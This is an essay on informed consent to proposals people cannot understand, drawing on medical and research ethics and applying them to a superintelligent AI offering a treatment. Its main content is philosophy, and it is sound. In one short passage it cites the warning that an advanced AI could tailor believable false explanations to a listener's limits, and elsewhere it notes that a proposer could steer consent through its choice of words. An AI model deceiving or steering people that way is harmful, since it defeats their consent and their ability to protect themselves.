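# Informed consent to proposals people cannot understand: surrogates, fiduciaries and personal AI advocates

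## What informed consent asks for, and what a comprehension gap is

Informed consent is the permission that a capable person gives, freely and with adequate understanding, for something that would otherwise wrong her. Most of the thinking about it comes from medicine and research, where doctors need it before they operate and researchers need it before they enrol a volunteer in a trial. It normally relies on somebody being able to explain the proposal well enough for the person to judge it. A superintelligent AI, one whose abilities far exceed any human's across the board, might offer people things that would greatly benefit them but that no human could understand, however honest and patient the explanation. Something else, such as a trusted expert or a personal AI, might then have to stand in for the person's own understanding. Whether any substitute works depends on what consent does and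 which part of it such an offer would damage.

### What consent does

A surgeon who cuts into an unwilling person commits assault, but the same cut is ordinary medicine if the patient has agreed to it. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd wrote in 1996 of the moral "magic" of consent, its power to make a wrongful act permissible. In this kind of consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person agrees to let someone else do something to her under a certain description. For example, a man who lets a physician touch him as part of an examination for testicular cancer has not given the physician permission to touch him for another purpose.

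The requirement gives the patient a veto. A substantial intervention in a capable adult's body is normally wrong without her valid consent, even if it would help her, her doctors recommend it, and she agreed to it last week before changing her mind. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion at the risk of her life, so the rule must protect something besides health. Since the 1970s most bioethicists have held that it protects autonomy, a person's rule over her own life. Some defend it instead on grounds of protection from harm, trust or self-ownership. All of these justifications, including autonomy, face objections.

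Writers usually identify five elements of valid consent. The person must have capacity, which means she can take in the facts relevant to the decision at hand, see that they apply to her, reason from them and reach a choice. Whoever asks for consent must disclose the relevant information, and she must understand certain things about what she is agreeing to. Her decision must be voluntary, which excludes threats and, on many accounts, offers so attractive that they cloud her judgment. She must also authorise the act, by a signature or a gesture such as holding out an arm for the needle, because in medicine a private feeling of willingness does not give permission.

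People can easily fail to understand what is disclosed to them. A form that lists every serious risk can be so long that the patient takes in none of them. Even after a clear explanation in plain language, many trial participants don't realise that they may receive a placebo, or that the trial is meant to produce knowledge and may not benefit their health. Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand for her consent to count.

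### How medicine and research came to require it

For most of history, doctors did not seek informed consent. One Hippocratic text advises the physician to "Conceal most things from the patient". A character in Plato's *Laws* laughs at doctors who explain, because the sick man "does not want to be made a doctor, but to get well".

In research, the change followed atrocities and scandals. In 1947, during the Nuremberg trials, jurists wrote standards for judging doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. *The Nuremberg Code* (1949), as printed in the official trial record, opens with the rule that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". The subject must have legal capacity, free power of choice, and "sufficient knowledge and comprehension of the elements of the subject matter involved". The experimenter must tell the subject the experiment's purpose and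 method and all the hazards that can reasonably be expected. The experimenter is personally responsible for checking the quality of the consent and may not delegate that duty with impunity.

American researchers kept breaking these rules for decades. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched untreated syphilis run its course in 399 poor Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama. According to the encyclopedia entry *The Belmont Report*, the service lied to the men about the study and withheld penicillin after doctors knew it worked. In 1974 a new law created a national commission on research ethics, which published the Belmont Report in 1979. The report, which the US health department (HHS) presents in *Read the Belmont Report*, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Investigators have to fit the explanation to the subject's abilities and make sure she has understood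 it, with a test if necessary, and this duty grows with the risk. When immaturity or mental disability severely limits comprehension, the report calls for protection by third parties who are likely to understand the subject's situation and act in her interest. This remedy depends on finding another person who is better placed to judge than she is.

In ordinary treatment the change came through the courts. In 1954 Martin Salgo, who had poor circulation in his legs, let doctors at Stanford's university hospital inject dye into his aorta for an X-ray. He woke the next day with his legs paralysed. His doctors admitted that they had not fully explained the procedure or its dangers, and a jury awarded him damages. In *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*, the appeal court reversed the verdict because of legal errors, but its opinion introduced the term "informed consent", according to the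 summary of the legal analysis *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy*. Older law had obliged doctors to reveal only the nature of the procedure. Professor Katz, quoted in LSU Law Center's *Informed Consent*, dated informed consent litigation from this 1957 decision because the court seemed to recognise for the first time that a physician might be liable for withholding other important information.

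The courts also limited what doctors must tell patients. In *Arato v. Avedon* (1993, excerpted by the legal research service Alexi), California's Supreme Court noted that its leading case on informed consent had not required a "mini-course in medical science". So a patient needs to know what a treatment is likely to do to her, but she doesn't need to understand in any depth why it works.

### The comprehension gap

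A comprehension gap is a difference in ability so large that one side cannot understand the other's proposal even after full disclosure and patient explanation. People also fail to understand proposals for milder reasons. Sorting all these failures into three degrees is useful because the remedy depends on the degree.

In the mildest cases, the person lacks information. Salgo did not know that the injection could paralyse him, and one sentence would have told him. This is not strictly a comprehension gap, because disclosure solves the problem, but the law of informed consent developed around such cases.

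The comprehension gap is larger when a patient has the information but lacks the time or ability to work through it. A patient can't learn immunology before Thursday's appointment, and some patients couldn't learn it in twenty years. Disclosure and careful explanation may both fail here, but a specialist or a well-read friend can work through the information and report back in terms she understands.

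At the far end, neither she nor anyone she could ask has the concepts in which the options are stated. The computer scientist Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that humans "could not have dreamed of", and that human concepts would fit them badly at best. He can't give an example, because a human can't describe an option no human could think of, so he writes imaginary memoirs of people who serve ants. In one, people rewarded for killing anteaters start to farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they cannot form the idea of an anteater farm.

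Two of the other memoirs bear more directly on consent. In one, the humans may inform the ants but may not act for them. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they never manage to explain what an infectious disease is, so a fungus kills the colonies. A comprehension gap can therefore be partial, with some results getting across while the explanation does not. In the other memoir, the humans may act, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They lead sick ants away from the nest but may not develop an antifungal, and the colonies collapse again. If humans refused every proposal they could not understand, they might suffer similar losses.

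It is not known whether any option lies so far beyond human reach. Conitzer considers a milder future in which AI understands each subject about as well as a gifted person could after a lifetime of study, or as well as a few generations of people working together could. People could then still contribute usefully with a lot of effort and help, though time and ability would limit them. He doubts that this will last, and cites quantum physics, which is still unintuitive after a century. That is weak evidence, because physicists state quantum theory precisely and calculate with it every day, and humans, unlike ants, can use language and mathematics to build new concepts. His stronger argument is that ruling out such options would require knowing that nothing important lies beyond what human brains can learn, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that.

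In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) made an early and broader claim that no human can completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions by an intelligent system. He called this incomprehensibility. Ideally, he argued, an explanation is a proof that the decision was right, such as a demonstration that a chess program's queen sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. But a proof can be too long for anyone to get through in the time they have, or too complex for any human to understand. Disclosure doesn't help, because an engineer could in principle rewrite any neural network as a giant tree of "if" statements, and people could still read every line without understanding the whole.

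Yampolskiy's standard is very high, though. Nobody completely understands a fully accurate account of a hip replacement either, yet patients validly consent to the operation. He supports the claim with analogies from data compression, Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the limits of simple computing machines. These make it plausible that humans won't be able to understand some explanations, but they don't establish that the facts a patient needs are beyond human understanding.

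### What the gap is not

A comprehension gap differs from incapacity. A patient in a coma or with advanced dementia lacks abilities that adults normally have, and other adults can decide for her because they still have them. A person facing a comprehension gap may have all her normal abilities and fall short only relative to the superintelligent system asking for her agreement, as her doctor and lawyer would too. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. If capacity means the ability to understand the facts relevant to a particular decision, one could argue that every human lacks capacity for some decisions. But that view would take away competent adults' right to decide because a machine is more intelligent than they are, and no other human would be better placed to exercise that right for them.

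A comprehension gap also differs from deception, which involves planting a false belief or hiding a true one. The gap would remain even if the proposer were perfectly honest. But the two can overlap. Bioethicists count it as deceit when a doctor explains a bad prognosis in Latin so that the patient won't follow, and a system that described a true mechanism in impenetrable terms to impress people would be doing much the same. A gap also makes lies harder to catch. Yampolskiy warned that an advanced AI could tailor believable false explanations to a particular listener's mental limits.

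Opacity also differs from a comprehension gap. Yampolskiy's example is a neural network that weighs a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant and answers yes or no. A full account of the weights would be useless to the applicant, and an account of only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted. She cannot follow the reasoning, but she knows exactly what "your loan is refused" means. With a comprehension gap, she cannot understand part of what the system proposes to do.

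### Ana and the immune treatment

In a hypothetical case, a superintelligent medical system offers Ana, a capable adult, an irreversible change to her immune system. The system predicts that the change will give her many more healthy years, but the mechanism rests on concepts that no human biologist has.

Ana can understand much of this. She knows that she may decline the offer, what more healthy years would mean for her, and what "permanent" means. She can't understand why the treatment works or what else it may do.

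Understanding is the only element of informed consent in doubt in Ana's case. She has capacity, the proposer can disclose everything it knows, and she can sign. Nobody threatens her, and the appeal of a long life doesn't by itself make the offer suspect. The change to her body would be large and permanent, so it calls for the most careful consent.

Ana's ignorance of how the treatment works would not trouble a court much. People took aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it acts. Her ignorance of the treatment's other effects is a harder problem. The proposer could list the side effects that have names, with a probability for each, and Ana could weigh those as any patient does. But the treatment might also have effects for which she has no concept, and she could not tell whether the list was complete. A record of earlier patients, if there were one, would reveal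 mainly the effects that people know to look for. Her situation also differs from an early drug trial, where nobody yet knows the side effects and bioethicists generally accept that consent is still valid. The proposer may know what the effects are and have no way to explain them to her.

Ana's consent also depends on the description she agrees to. She would say yes to "a change to my immune system that gives me more healthy years". If the change also does something that those words leave out, it isn't obvious that she has agreed to that part, any more than the man in the clinic agreed to whatever else his physician might do. She also couldn't withdraw later, as a research subject ordinarily can. Permanence alone doesn't make consent invalid, since surgeons remove limbs and organs with valid consent, but it takes away the usual remedy for agreeing too soon.

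Her refusal raises fewer difficulties than her consent, because a capable adult can validly refuse a treatment she doesn't understand. But by refusing she could lose decades of health, much as the ants lost their colonies without the antifungal. The harder question is whether her consent can be valid when she doesn't understand the treatment, and who or what could make it so.

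## How much a consenting person must understand

Some philosophers require so much understanding for valid consent that Ana's consent would be invalid, as would much of the consent that hospitals collect every day.

### The standard view

The bioethicists Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich call the position that a person must understand whatever the other side has to disclose to her the "standard view". Their paper *What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* (2021) traces it through the main documents of research ethics, starting with the Nuremberg Code. The guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences list 26 items that researchers must tell a volunteer, and require them to ensure that she has adequately understood the information. None of these documents requires complete understanding. On a charitable reading, a volunteer understands the risks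 adequately if she knows roughly how bad and how likely the most common and the most serious harms are.

The simplest argument for the standard view is that disclosure would be pointless if the listener didn't have to understand it. A deeper argument appeals to autonomy, since a man who signs for a prostate operation without knowing that it will leave him sterile has not decided to become sterile. Defenders of the view differ over which facts a person must understand. Some choose the facts that bear on her interests, so that she can protect herself. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in a 1986 history of informed consent, chose the facts that would sway her decision, so that she can act on her own values. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill arrive at a similar requirement by treating consent as communication, which fails if one side doesn't understand.

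A case in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) shows how demanding a requirement of understanding is. Miguel has stage IV lung cancer and few treatments left. His oncologist tells him about a trial of an experimental vaccine that may help his immune system kill the cancer cells. It is a phase 1 trial, the earliest stage of testing in people, so he is very unlikely to benefit. The oncologist gives him a form that covers the purpose, procedures, risks, benefits and alternatives, talks him through the main points and answers his questions. Miguel happily agrees. A week later, after the first injection, she asks if he is worried about the risks. He is surprised to hear of any, and says he is sure it's safe because she is a doctor.

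On the standard view Miguel's consent was invalid, although his oncologist did about as much as anyone could ask.

### What patients and volunteers actually understand

Miguel is fictional, but there are many real patients like him. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of trial participants, or of parents and guardians who had agreed on a child's behalf. They estimated the share who understood each part of what they had agreed to:

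| What participants had to understand | Share who did |
|---|---|
| They may withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They are taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Participation is voluntary | 74.7% |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| The trial compares treatments | 62.9% |
| What a placebo is for | 53.3% |
| Randomisation (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% |

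Only 54.9% could name at least one risk, and the figures had not improved over thirty years. However, the studies varied a lot. Some researchers questioned people straight after the consent discussion and others waited months or years, so the results partly reflect forgetting.

The errors can be serious. In a 2001 survey of American cancer patients in trials, cited by Millum and Bromwich, 29% agreed that the trial treatment had been proven the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Almost two-thirds did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. In *The reality of informed consent* (2021), Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed fewer studies than Tam and colleagues and found lower comprehension. Only a small minority of patients clearly understood everything they had agreed to.

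Patients are also poor judges of their own understanding. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a 2026 Romanian survey, found that how much patients thought they had understood did not match how they did when tested.

If the standard view is right, these results mean that a large share of trial participants never gave valid consent, and that researchers have been wronging so many people that most trials ought to stop until every volunteer can be tested. If that conclusion is absurd, the standard is too high. Most researchers act as though it is too high, at least when pressed. Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt asked a panel of experts to agree on the facts a person must understand before giving samples to a biobank, which stores tissue for research. They then showed the panel that a third of potential participants still missed some of those facts after a review and a second test. On several items,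 more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to exclude the people who had failed, and many couldn't reconcile this with their own views about consent.

The law professor Valerie Koch would keep the high standard. In *Reforming Informed Consent to Include Comprehension* (2024), she points out that American law judges consent only by what the doctor disclosed, so a patient can agree to major surgery with little idea of the risks and still count as informed. In a review she cites, patients with less education understood less in 10 of the 19 studies that examined education. She wants courts to ask whether the individual patient understood the risks, benefits and alternatives, though she admits that this is hard to measure. Her rule would push doctors to explain better, but it would also bar Ana's treatment if Ana could not understand some of its risks, however much she wanted it.

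### Three things to understand

Millum and Bromwich escape the dilemma by separating what the doctor must disclose from what the patient must understand. Suppose Miguel's vaccine has four risks, two of which no scientist has discovered. His oncologist tells him about the other two and adds that there may be more, and he understands her and agrees. His consent is surely valid, because otherwise nobody could consent to an experimental drug. Now suppose she knows of a third risk and doesn't tell him. His consent now looks invalid, yet he understands the same facts and is equally able to protect his interests. The only difference is that she withheld a risk she knew about.

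On this account, disclosure exists mainly to stop the person asking for consent from controlling the answer. *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum, 2013) had earlier described such control as a form of fraud, which can occur even when the motive is kind. Its real example comes from the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, where researchers injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients in 1963. The physician told the patients the injection was a skin test for immunity and that a lump would form and go away. He left out the word "cancer". The researchers feared it would frighten people and thought it immaterial because the body would react to any foreign cells.

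A person asking for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. She must also put it in a form the listener can be expected to follow, which rules out tricks such as giving a prognosis in Latin. But if she gives him a fair opportunity to understand and he doesn't take it, his consent can still be valid.

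The person giving consent needs to understand much less. She must know that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. Millum and Bromwich derive these requirements from what it takes to consent at all. If a patient mishears a request to draw his blood as a question about traffic on the highway, his "yes" does not permit the blood draw. But a person can agree to an act without knowing its risks or purpose. For example, someone might lend a friend the car for an hour without asking why.

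Miguel passes this test because he knew he was agreeing to an experimental injection. Most of the people in Tam and colleagues' studies would pass too, which would justify the calm reaction to those figures.

The argument has a weak point, though. The case of the undiscovered risks shows that consent can be valid when nobody knows about a danger, but not that it is valid when the doctor knows about a grave danger, has explained it, and can see the patient hasn't taken it in. Millum and Bromwich discuss this problem using the example of Billy, who has epilepsy and agrees to an experimental brain implant after staring out of the window during the explanation. He realises that surgeons will open his skull but probably not that the risks are serious. Millum and Bromwich agree that it seems wrong to enrol him, but they attribute this to researchers' further duty to help people decide well, which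 gets stronger as the stakes rise. On their view, his consent may be valid even though the researchers should hold off on enrolling him.

### Description and context

In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty (2020) thinks that cases like Billy's can involve a failure of consent itself. He separates two possible conditions on valid consent. The Description Understanding Condition requires a person to understand a rudimentary description of the action she consents to. The Context Understanding Condition requires her also to understand the action's purposes, risks and benefits, and similar facts about the relevant alternatives. Millum and Bromwich accept something like the first condition and reject the second. Dougherty defends the second but is only tentative about the first.

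His main example is a refugee trapped in a shelter that mortar fire has half destroyed. A medic can pull her out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysing her. He can wait for engineers who could free her safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter collapses first and kills her. Or he can prop up the shelter with a beam, which would crush her foot. They share no language, but he conveys by gestures that he could move her, and she gives a thumbs-up.

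She understands the act, and the medic has withheld nothing he could have told her, so her consent is hard to fault on Millum and Bromwich's account. Yet if she is paralysed, it seems wrong for the medic to say that she agreed to it. Dougherty concludes that a person has to be in a good enough position to choose, even if the other party is blameless. He argues from the purpose of consent, which is to protect people from one another while letting them relax that protection when they would gain from doing so. If the standard is too low they lose the protection, and if it is too high they lose the gains.

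This account requires less understanding than the standard view does. A person must understand the major risks and benefits and know that alternatives exist, but may not need to understand minor side effects or the purpose of a study. Dougherty also allows that a patient who tries and fails to understand what a side effect is can sometimes still accept the risk, provided she knows that it exists, how likely it is and roughly how bad it is. Miguel knew none of this about the vaccine, so his consent probably wasn't valid. Whether real trial participants gave valid consent depends on which facts they missed. The 48% who didn't understand randomisation may still have done so, but the consent of those who thought the treatment carried no extra risk is more doubtful.

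Dougherty's doubt about the description condition comes from cases where people agree to be surprised. Taylor asks Cameron, "I'd like to surprise you by doing something to you unannounced. May I?" and Cameron agrees. Cameron seems to have consented to an act without knowing even its basic nature. The usual reply is that people have a rough idea of what a surprise might include, which is why Cameron could complain about a punch. But Taylor might stroke a tendon in Cameron's forearm so that the fingers curl by themselves, which Cameron might never have imagined was possible. A defender of the description condition must then say that Cameron did not consent to this, although Taylor may have been permitted to do it because Cameron wanted a new experience. Dougherty leans towards that reply but finds the debate closely balanced.

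### What Ana's consent could satisfy

On the standard view, Ana's consent fails if she can't understand effects of the treatment that matter to her decision. A softer view would require her to understand only what she can. Millum and Bromwich reject this change because a patient might be able to understand a fact that the researcher doesn't know. Another problem is that the less Ana could understand, the less she would need to, so consent would become easier as the comprehension gap grew.

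Her consent could be valid on Millum and Bromwich's account. She knows that she is being asked to consent and how to answer. The remaining question is whether she knows what she is consenting to if she understands it as "a permanent change to my immune system".

Their answer to a smaller version of this problem uses the example of Vincent, who agrees to let a doctor insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He pictures the thin needle used for blood tests, but the doctor uses a gun needle, a much larger kind he has never heard of. If Vincent took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he has consented, because his general concept covers the gun needle even though he lacks the specialist's concept of it. If he took the word to mean only the thin kind, he has not consented to the large one.

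Ana is like Vincent if she takes the words broadly, to mean some lasting change in how her body fights disease, and the treatment is such a change. She then authorises it without the concepts that would specify it further. But the words also limit what she permits, as they did for the man who agreed only to a cancer examination. A useful test from Tom Walker, whom Dougherty quotes, is whether it would be wrong to do the thing, under that description, without specific consent to it. Ana's phrase doesn't cover changes to her moods or memory, and she would want to be asked about those separately. The description is therefore good enough for a change that stays within what people ordinarily mean by the immune system, and only the proposer knows if this one does. The Brooklyn patients also agreed to a test of immunity, but the description left out the fact they would have cared about most.

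The disclosure half of the account is harder to apply. In one version of Miguel's story his doctor doesn't know about a risk, and in the other she hides it. Ana's proposer knows about the effects but can't convey them. That isn't withholding in the ordinary sense, so the proposer seems to meet the requirement if it tells her everything it can, including that some effects can't be explained. But it still has to compress what it knows into a few sentences, and its choice of sentences may determine her answer, so even an honest proposer could steer her without meaning to. As in Billy's case, valid consent would not end the matter. Because the stakes are high and the change is permanent, the duty to help her decide well is at its strongest, and explanation alone can't fulfill it.

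Dougherty holds that one person can't justify an act by pointing to another's choice if he *knows* that she chose as she did because she was too poorly placed to choose well. Ignorance that everyone shares therefore doesn't trouble Dougherty much. Ana's ignorance is one-sided, like the refugee's, but the proposer can talk to her, as the medic could not talk to the refugee. It might tell her that there is one chance in fifty of an effect that she would mind about as much as going deaf. If that comparison is accurate, she knows that there is a risk and how large it is, which may be enough for her to accept it. She can't check the comparison herself, so the next question is whether she may rely on somebody else's word.

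If some effects are not comparable to anything in Ana's experience, then on Dougherty's account she can't validly consent. Anyone proposing to alter her would be in the position of the medic, who has to act in the refugee's best interests and still count a thumbs-down from her as a reason against moving her. That rule is reasonable for somebody lying under a collapsing building, but it is much harder to accept as a licence to alter Ana, who is healthy enough to wait and to say no.

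### How far better explanation helps

Doctors might avoid some of these difficulties by explaining things better. One simple method is teach-back, in which the clinician asks the patient to repeat the explanation in her own words and corrects any mistakes. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, a 2022 review, reports that interactive methods like this appear to work better than leaflets or videos, though there are few trials in surgery. Clinicians rarely use teach-back, and in a 2021 survey of hospital trainees, only 17% routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans back to them.

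Researchers have also used language models to rewrite consent forms in simpler words. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) reports that GPT-4 lowered the median reading level of forms at 15 American medical centres from almost fourteen years of schooling to about nine. In a Korean study of liver surgery, the simplified text was easier to read, but reviewers rated its description of the risks lower. None of the document studies in the 2026 review showed that patients understood more.

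Conversation may do better than rewriting. In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues propose that a language model seek patients' consent to surgery, a job surgeons often hand to junior doctors. In their hypothetical example, Jane wants to have her fallopian tubes tied and can ask an app questions whenever she likes in the weeks before the operation. The app sends a transcript to her and her doctor, who deals with anything unresolved and briefly confirms her consent on the day. Their argument rests largely on the failings of the present system. In one survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% had taken consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. Surgical teams also often seek consent on the morning of the operation.

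In the sample conversation that Allen and colleagues print, the app lists six risks but leaves out pain after the operation, which comes up only when Jane complains that nobody told her. Jane could complain because she knows what pain is, but Ana would not know which effect was missing from her list.

*Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published up to early 2025. In one randomised trial, patients who went through consent with an AI tool understood the risks of their procedure significantly better than patients who saw only a physician. In another, on vasectomy, clinicians rated their patients' understanding at 8.8 with the tool and 6.7 without it, though these ratings were impressions rather than test results. Consultations with the tool were also about three minutes shorter. A 2025 pilot trial, *ChatGPT's role in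 alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, found less anxiety before knee replacement, but calmer patients may not be better informed. The reviewers had some concerns about bias in all the randomised trials, partly because patients know when they are talking to a machine.

Much of the remaining evidence is people's own opinion of how well they understood. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (2026) describes a survey in which over 80% of participants felt they understood a cancer trial better after reading GPT-4's summary of the consent form. The Romanian result is a reason to discount this finding. But most of these studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which have since been replaced by much stronger models, so current systems may well explain an operation better than the published trials suggest.

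A superintelligent explainer would presumably be better still, and could do far more than supply missing facts. It would have unlimited patience and could teach Ana as much immunology as she had time for. Tam and colleagues' figures suggest that many participants could benefit from this kind of help. Randomisation is no harder to understand than a coin toss, yet almost half of participants don't understand it, so most failures today involve ideas well within human understanding.

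But all these methods work by translating an expert's knowledge into terms that the patient already has or can learn in the time available. When no such terms exist, simplifying the text only removes more of the content. Teach-back has the same limit. Ana could repeat perfectly that the treatment permanently changes her immune system and should give her more healthy years, and a clinician would record that she had understood. No human clinician knows what the explanation left out, so none could find out what she had missed.

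## Consenting on the strength of someone else's understanding

Ana might still rely on an intermediary, a person or machine that stands between her and the proposer and helps to make the decision. Suppose hers understands the treatment completely, wants what is good for her and never lies to her. It would have to be another very capable AI system, because no human biologist has the concepts needed to understand the treatment. Whether anyone could build such a system is a separate problem. If it tells Ana the treatment is worth having, can its understanding make up for the gaps in hers?

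### Patients who would rather not know

In many jurisdictions, patients and research volunteers may decline some or all of the disclosure and still consent to the treatment or study. In *Waiver or Understanding*, a recorded University of Oxford seminar, the Duke philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan presents a dilemma based on this practice. Someone who waives a disclosure won't understand it unless she already knew the facts. So if understanding the disclosure is necessary for valid consent, people can't have a justified right to waive it and still consent. A defender could keep both claims by applying them to different parts of the disclosure, but then people could decline to hear only the facts they don't need to understand.

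Sreenivasan gives three cases in which a sensible person might want to decide without hearing everything. The first is a volunteer who worries about information overload, which can lead people to choose badly, and whose view of what matters differs from the one reflected in the standard form. Such differences can be large. In survey work by Beskow and Weinfurt on consent to biobanks, 95% of ethics board members rated the right to withdraw as extremely important to disclose, but only 58% of research subjects called it very important. The second is a dying patient whose last chance of an effective therapy is a trial. She trusts her doctor and has made up her mind, but fears that the details will scare her off, so she binds herself to her decision, like Ulysses at the mast. The third is an altruistic volunteer who wants to help science, doesn't care about the details, and has the same fear.

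Sreenivasan argues that anyone who values autonomy should allow these people their waiver, because choosing what to hear before a decision is a way of running one's own life. The later choice may be less autonomous because it is less informed, but a person can autonomously accept a limited loss of autonomy, even if she can't autonomously sell herself into slavery. The waiver can also be an informed choice, since a volunteer can know that a trial has a particular balance of risks and benefits without knowing what it is. Without a waiver, she must either listen or lose her place in the trial, and it makes little sense to invoke her autonomy to force conditions on her that she rejects. If autonomy supports a waiver that is inconsistent with the understanding requirement, it can't also support the requirement. Sreenivasan leaves open whether some other value could.

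A defender of the requirement can dispute what autonomy means. In *Waiver or Understanding?*, a summary of the talk, Crisp suggests that there may be several conceptions of autonomy and that we should ask which is best for a given purpose. If autonomy requires each important choice to be well informed, a person can't preserve it by agreeing to be uninformed.

The defender could also adopt a weaker rule, that a person must understand the disclosure unless she has chosen not to hear it. This concedes Sreenivasan's main point, but Ana still doesn't meet the rule, because she hasn't chosen her ignorance. She can make a similar choice by learning that the treatment has effects nobody can explain to her and deciding to go ahead. The important difference is that Sreenivasan's volunteers could change their minds and ask for the details, whereas nobody could explain them to Ana.

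An earlier argument by Sreenivasan (2003) comes closer to the idea that someone else's understanding can be enough. Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, reconstructs it in order to reject it. One reason to require understanding is that it lets people protect their own interests. But if reliable, independent reviewers have found that a trial's risks are worth running for the participant's own benefit, they have already protected her interests, even if she is confused about the risks. Bromwich replies that hardly any trials are like this, because researchers usually need extra blood draws, scans or lumbar punctures, which add risk without helping the participant. That is a good reply about trials, but it doesn't apply to Ana, whose treatment is meant solely for her benefit.

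### Consent that rests on trust

Many people who join trials make little use of the information they receive and agree because they trust the researcher. In 2017 Kongsholm and Kappel asked in the journal *Bioethics* whether this makes their consent morally worse. According to Segerdahl, in *Consent based on trust rather than information?*, they concluded that consent based on trust supports autonomy, voluntariness, and freedom from manipulation and exploitation as much as consent based on information does. This seems plausible, since a woman who follows the advice of a doctor she has known for twenty years is running her own life, and nobody has pressured her. Because researchers write the consent forms, reading one would also give her little protection against a manipulative researcher.

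Segerdahl agrees that trust matters but doubts that consent based on trust is a separate kind of consent. People would not believe the information if they didn't trust whoever gave it, and a researcher who explains a study carefully gives them a reason for trust. Matthew Cote, a physician, warns in a comment on the article that patients trust doctors to do what is best for them, but a doctor running a trial can't promise that joining is best for the patient, because the trial exists to find out. She also needs volunteers. Miguel wrongly assumed that his oncologist was acting as his doctor when she discussed the vaccine trial with him.

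*All you Need is Trust?*, a study of genomic research in Colombo, Sri Lanka, found a similar difference among participants. Some seemed to have agreed knowing that they did not fully understand the research, while others were plainly wrong about how they would benefit from it. Ana resembles the first group.

Martin (2023), in *Trustworthiness as information*, goes further than Kongsholm and Kappel by arguing that trust can satisfy the understanding requirement itself. Dougherty separated understanding an act's description from understanding its context, and Martin thinks either can be enough to change what the other person is allowed to do. He compares consent with delegation, which also changes what someone else may do. People who delegate often don't know exactly what the other person will do or what the risks are, but they trust that person. If that is enough for delegation, Martin argues,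 then someone's trustworthiness can count as a third kind of information and play the same role in consent as the other two.

A woman who asks her sister to manage her affairs for six months is trusting someone who acts for her. The comparison fits less well when the person asking for consent wants something for himself, as a researcher wants volunteers. Martin's argument therefore gives Ana more reason to rely on an intermediary that works for her than on the proposer's good character.

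### Assurances that a patient can check

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003) that we should take consent seriously mainly because it assures patients that nobody has deceived or coerced them. Procedures should therefore let patients control how much they are told and withdraw consent they have already given. Both powers make it safer for a patient to trust her doctor, because she can test that trust by asking for more if an answer sounds odd, and can leave if she dislikes what she hears.

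Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, argue that complete information is not a realistic goal because consent can't be fully specific, and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better. On their account, a person who consents sets aside particular obligations that others owe her, such as the obligation not to cut her, while leaving the rest in force.

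This account differs from the claim that doctors must obtain consent to maintain public trust in medicine. Eyal (2014), in *Using informed consent to save trust*, finds that this claim doesn't fit some common-sense judgments about consent. For example, a deception that nobody ever discovered would still wrong the patient, even though it left public trust intact.

If O'Neill is right, Ana's ignorance of immunology matters less than whether the proposer could deceive her and get away with it. An intermediary could help by asking questions Ana would never think of and noticing false answers she would accept. But she would then need some assurance about the intermediary too.

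### Waiving, delegating and deferring

Ana can rely on someone else in several ways, which differ in how much control she gives up. If she waives information, she makes the choice herself but tells the proposer to leave some of the information out. If she delegates the decision, the intermediary chooses, and it could accept the treatment while she is on holiday. If she defers to advice, she asks the intermediary what it recommends and then accepts or refuses the treatment herself.

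People can give up either information or the decision while keeping the other. The law professor Carl Schneider wrote about patients who want to be properly informed and then let a relative or doctor choose. In his University of Oxford talk, Sreenivasan says his own volunteers want the reverse, to choose without being informed.

Someone who defers may still hear everything she is able to follow and keep the right to reject the recommendation. In practice she may always accept it, because she has no basis for disagreeing, and then deferring looks a lot like delegating. But she could still reject it if the intermediary had got something wrong about her, such as how much she would mind losing her sense of smell.

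### The argument for delegated understanding

The case for letting the intermediary's understanding stand in for Ana's can be put in four steps:

1. A capable person may authorise someone else to decide a matter for her.
2. To do this validly, she must understand the other's role, the limits of its authority and why it deserves her trust. She need not understand the matter it will decide.
3. Ana can understand these things about her intermediary.
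4. So consent that she gives through the intermediary, within those limits, can be valid.

Such arrangements are common. A client can authorise her lawyer to settle a claim for anything above £50,000 without understanding the law the claim depends on.

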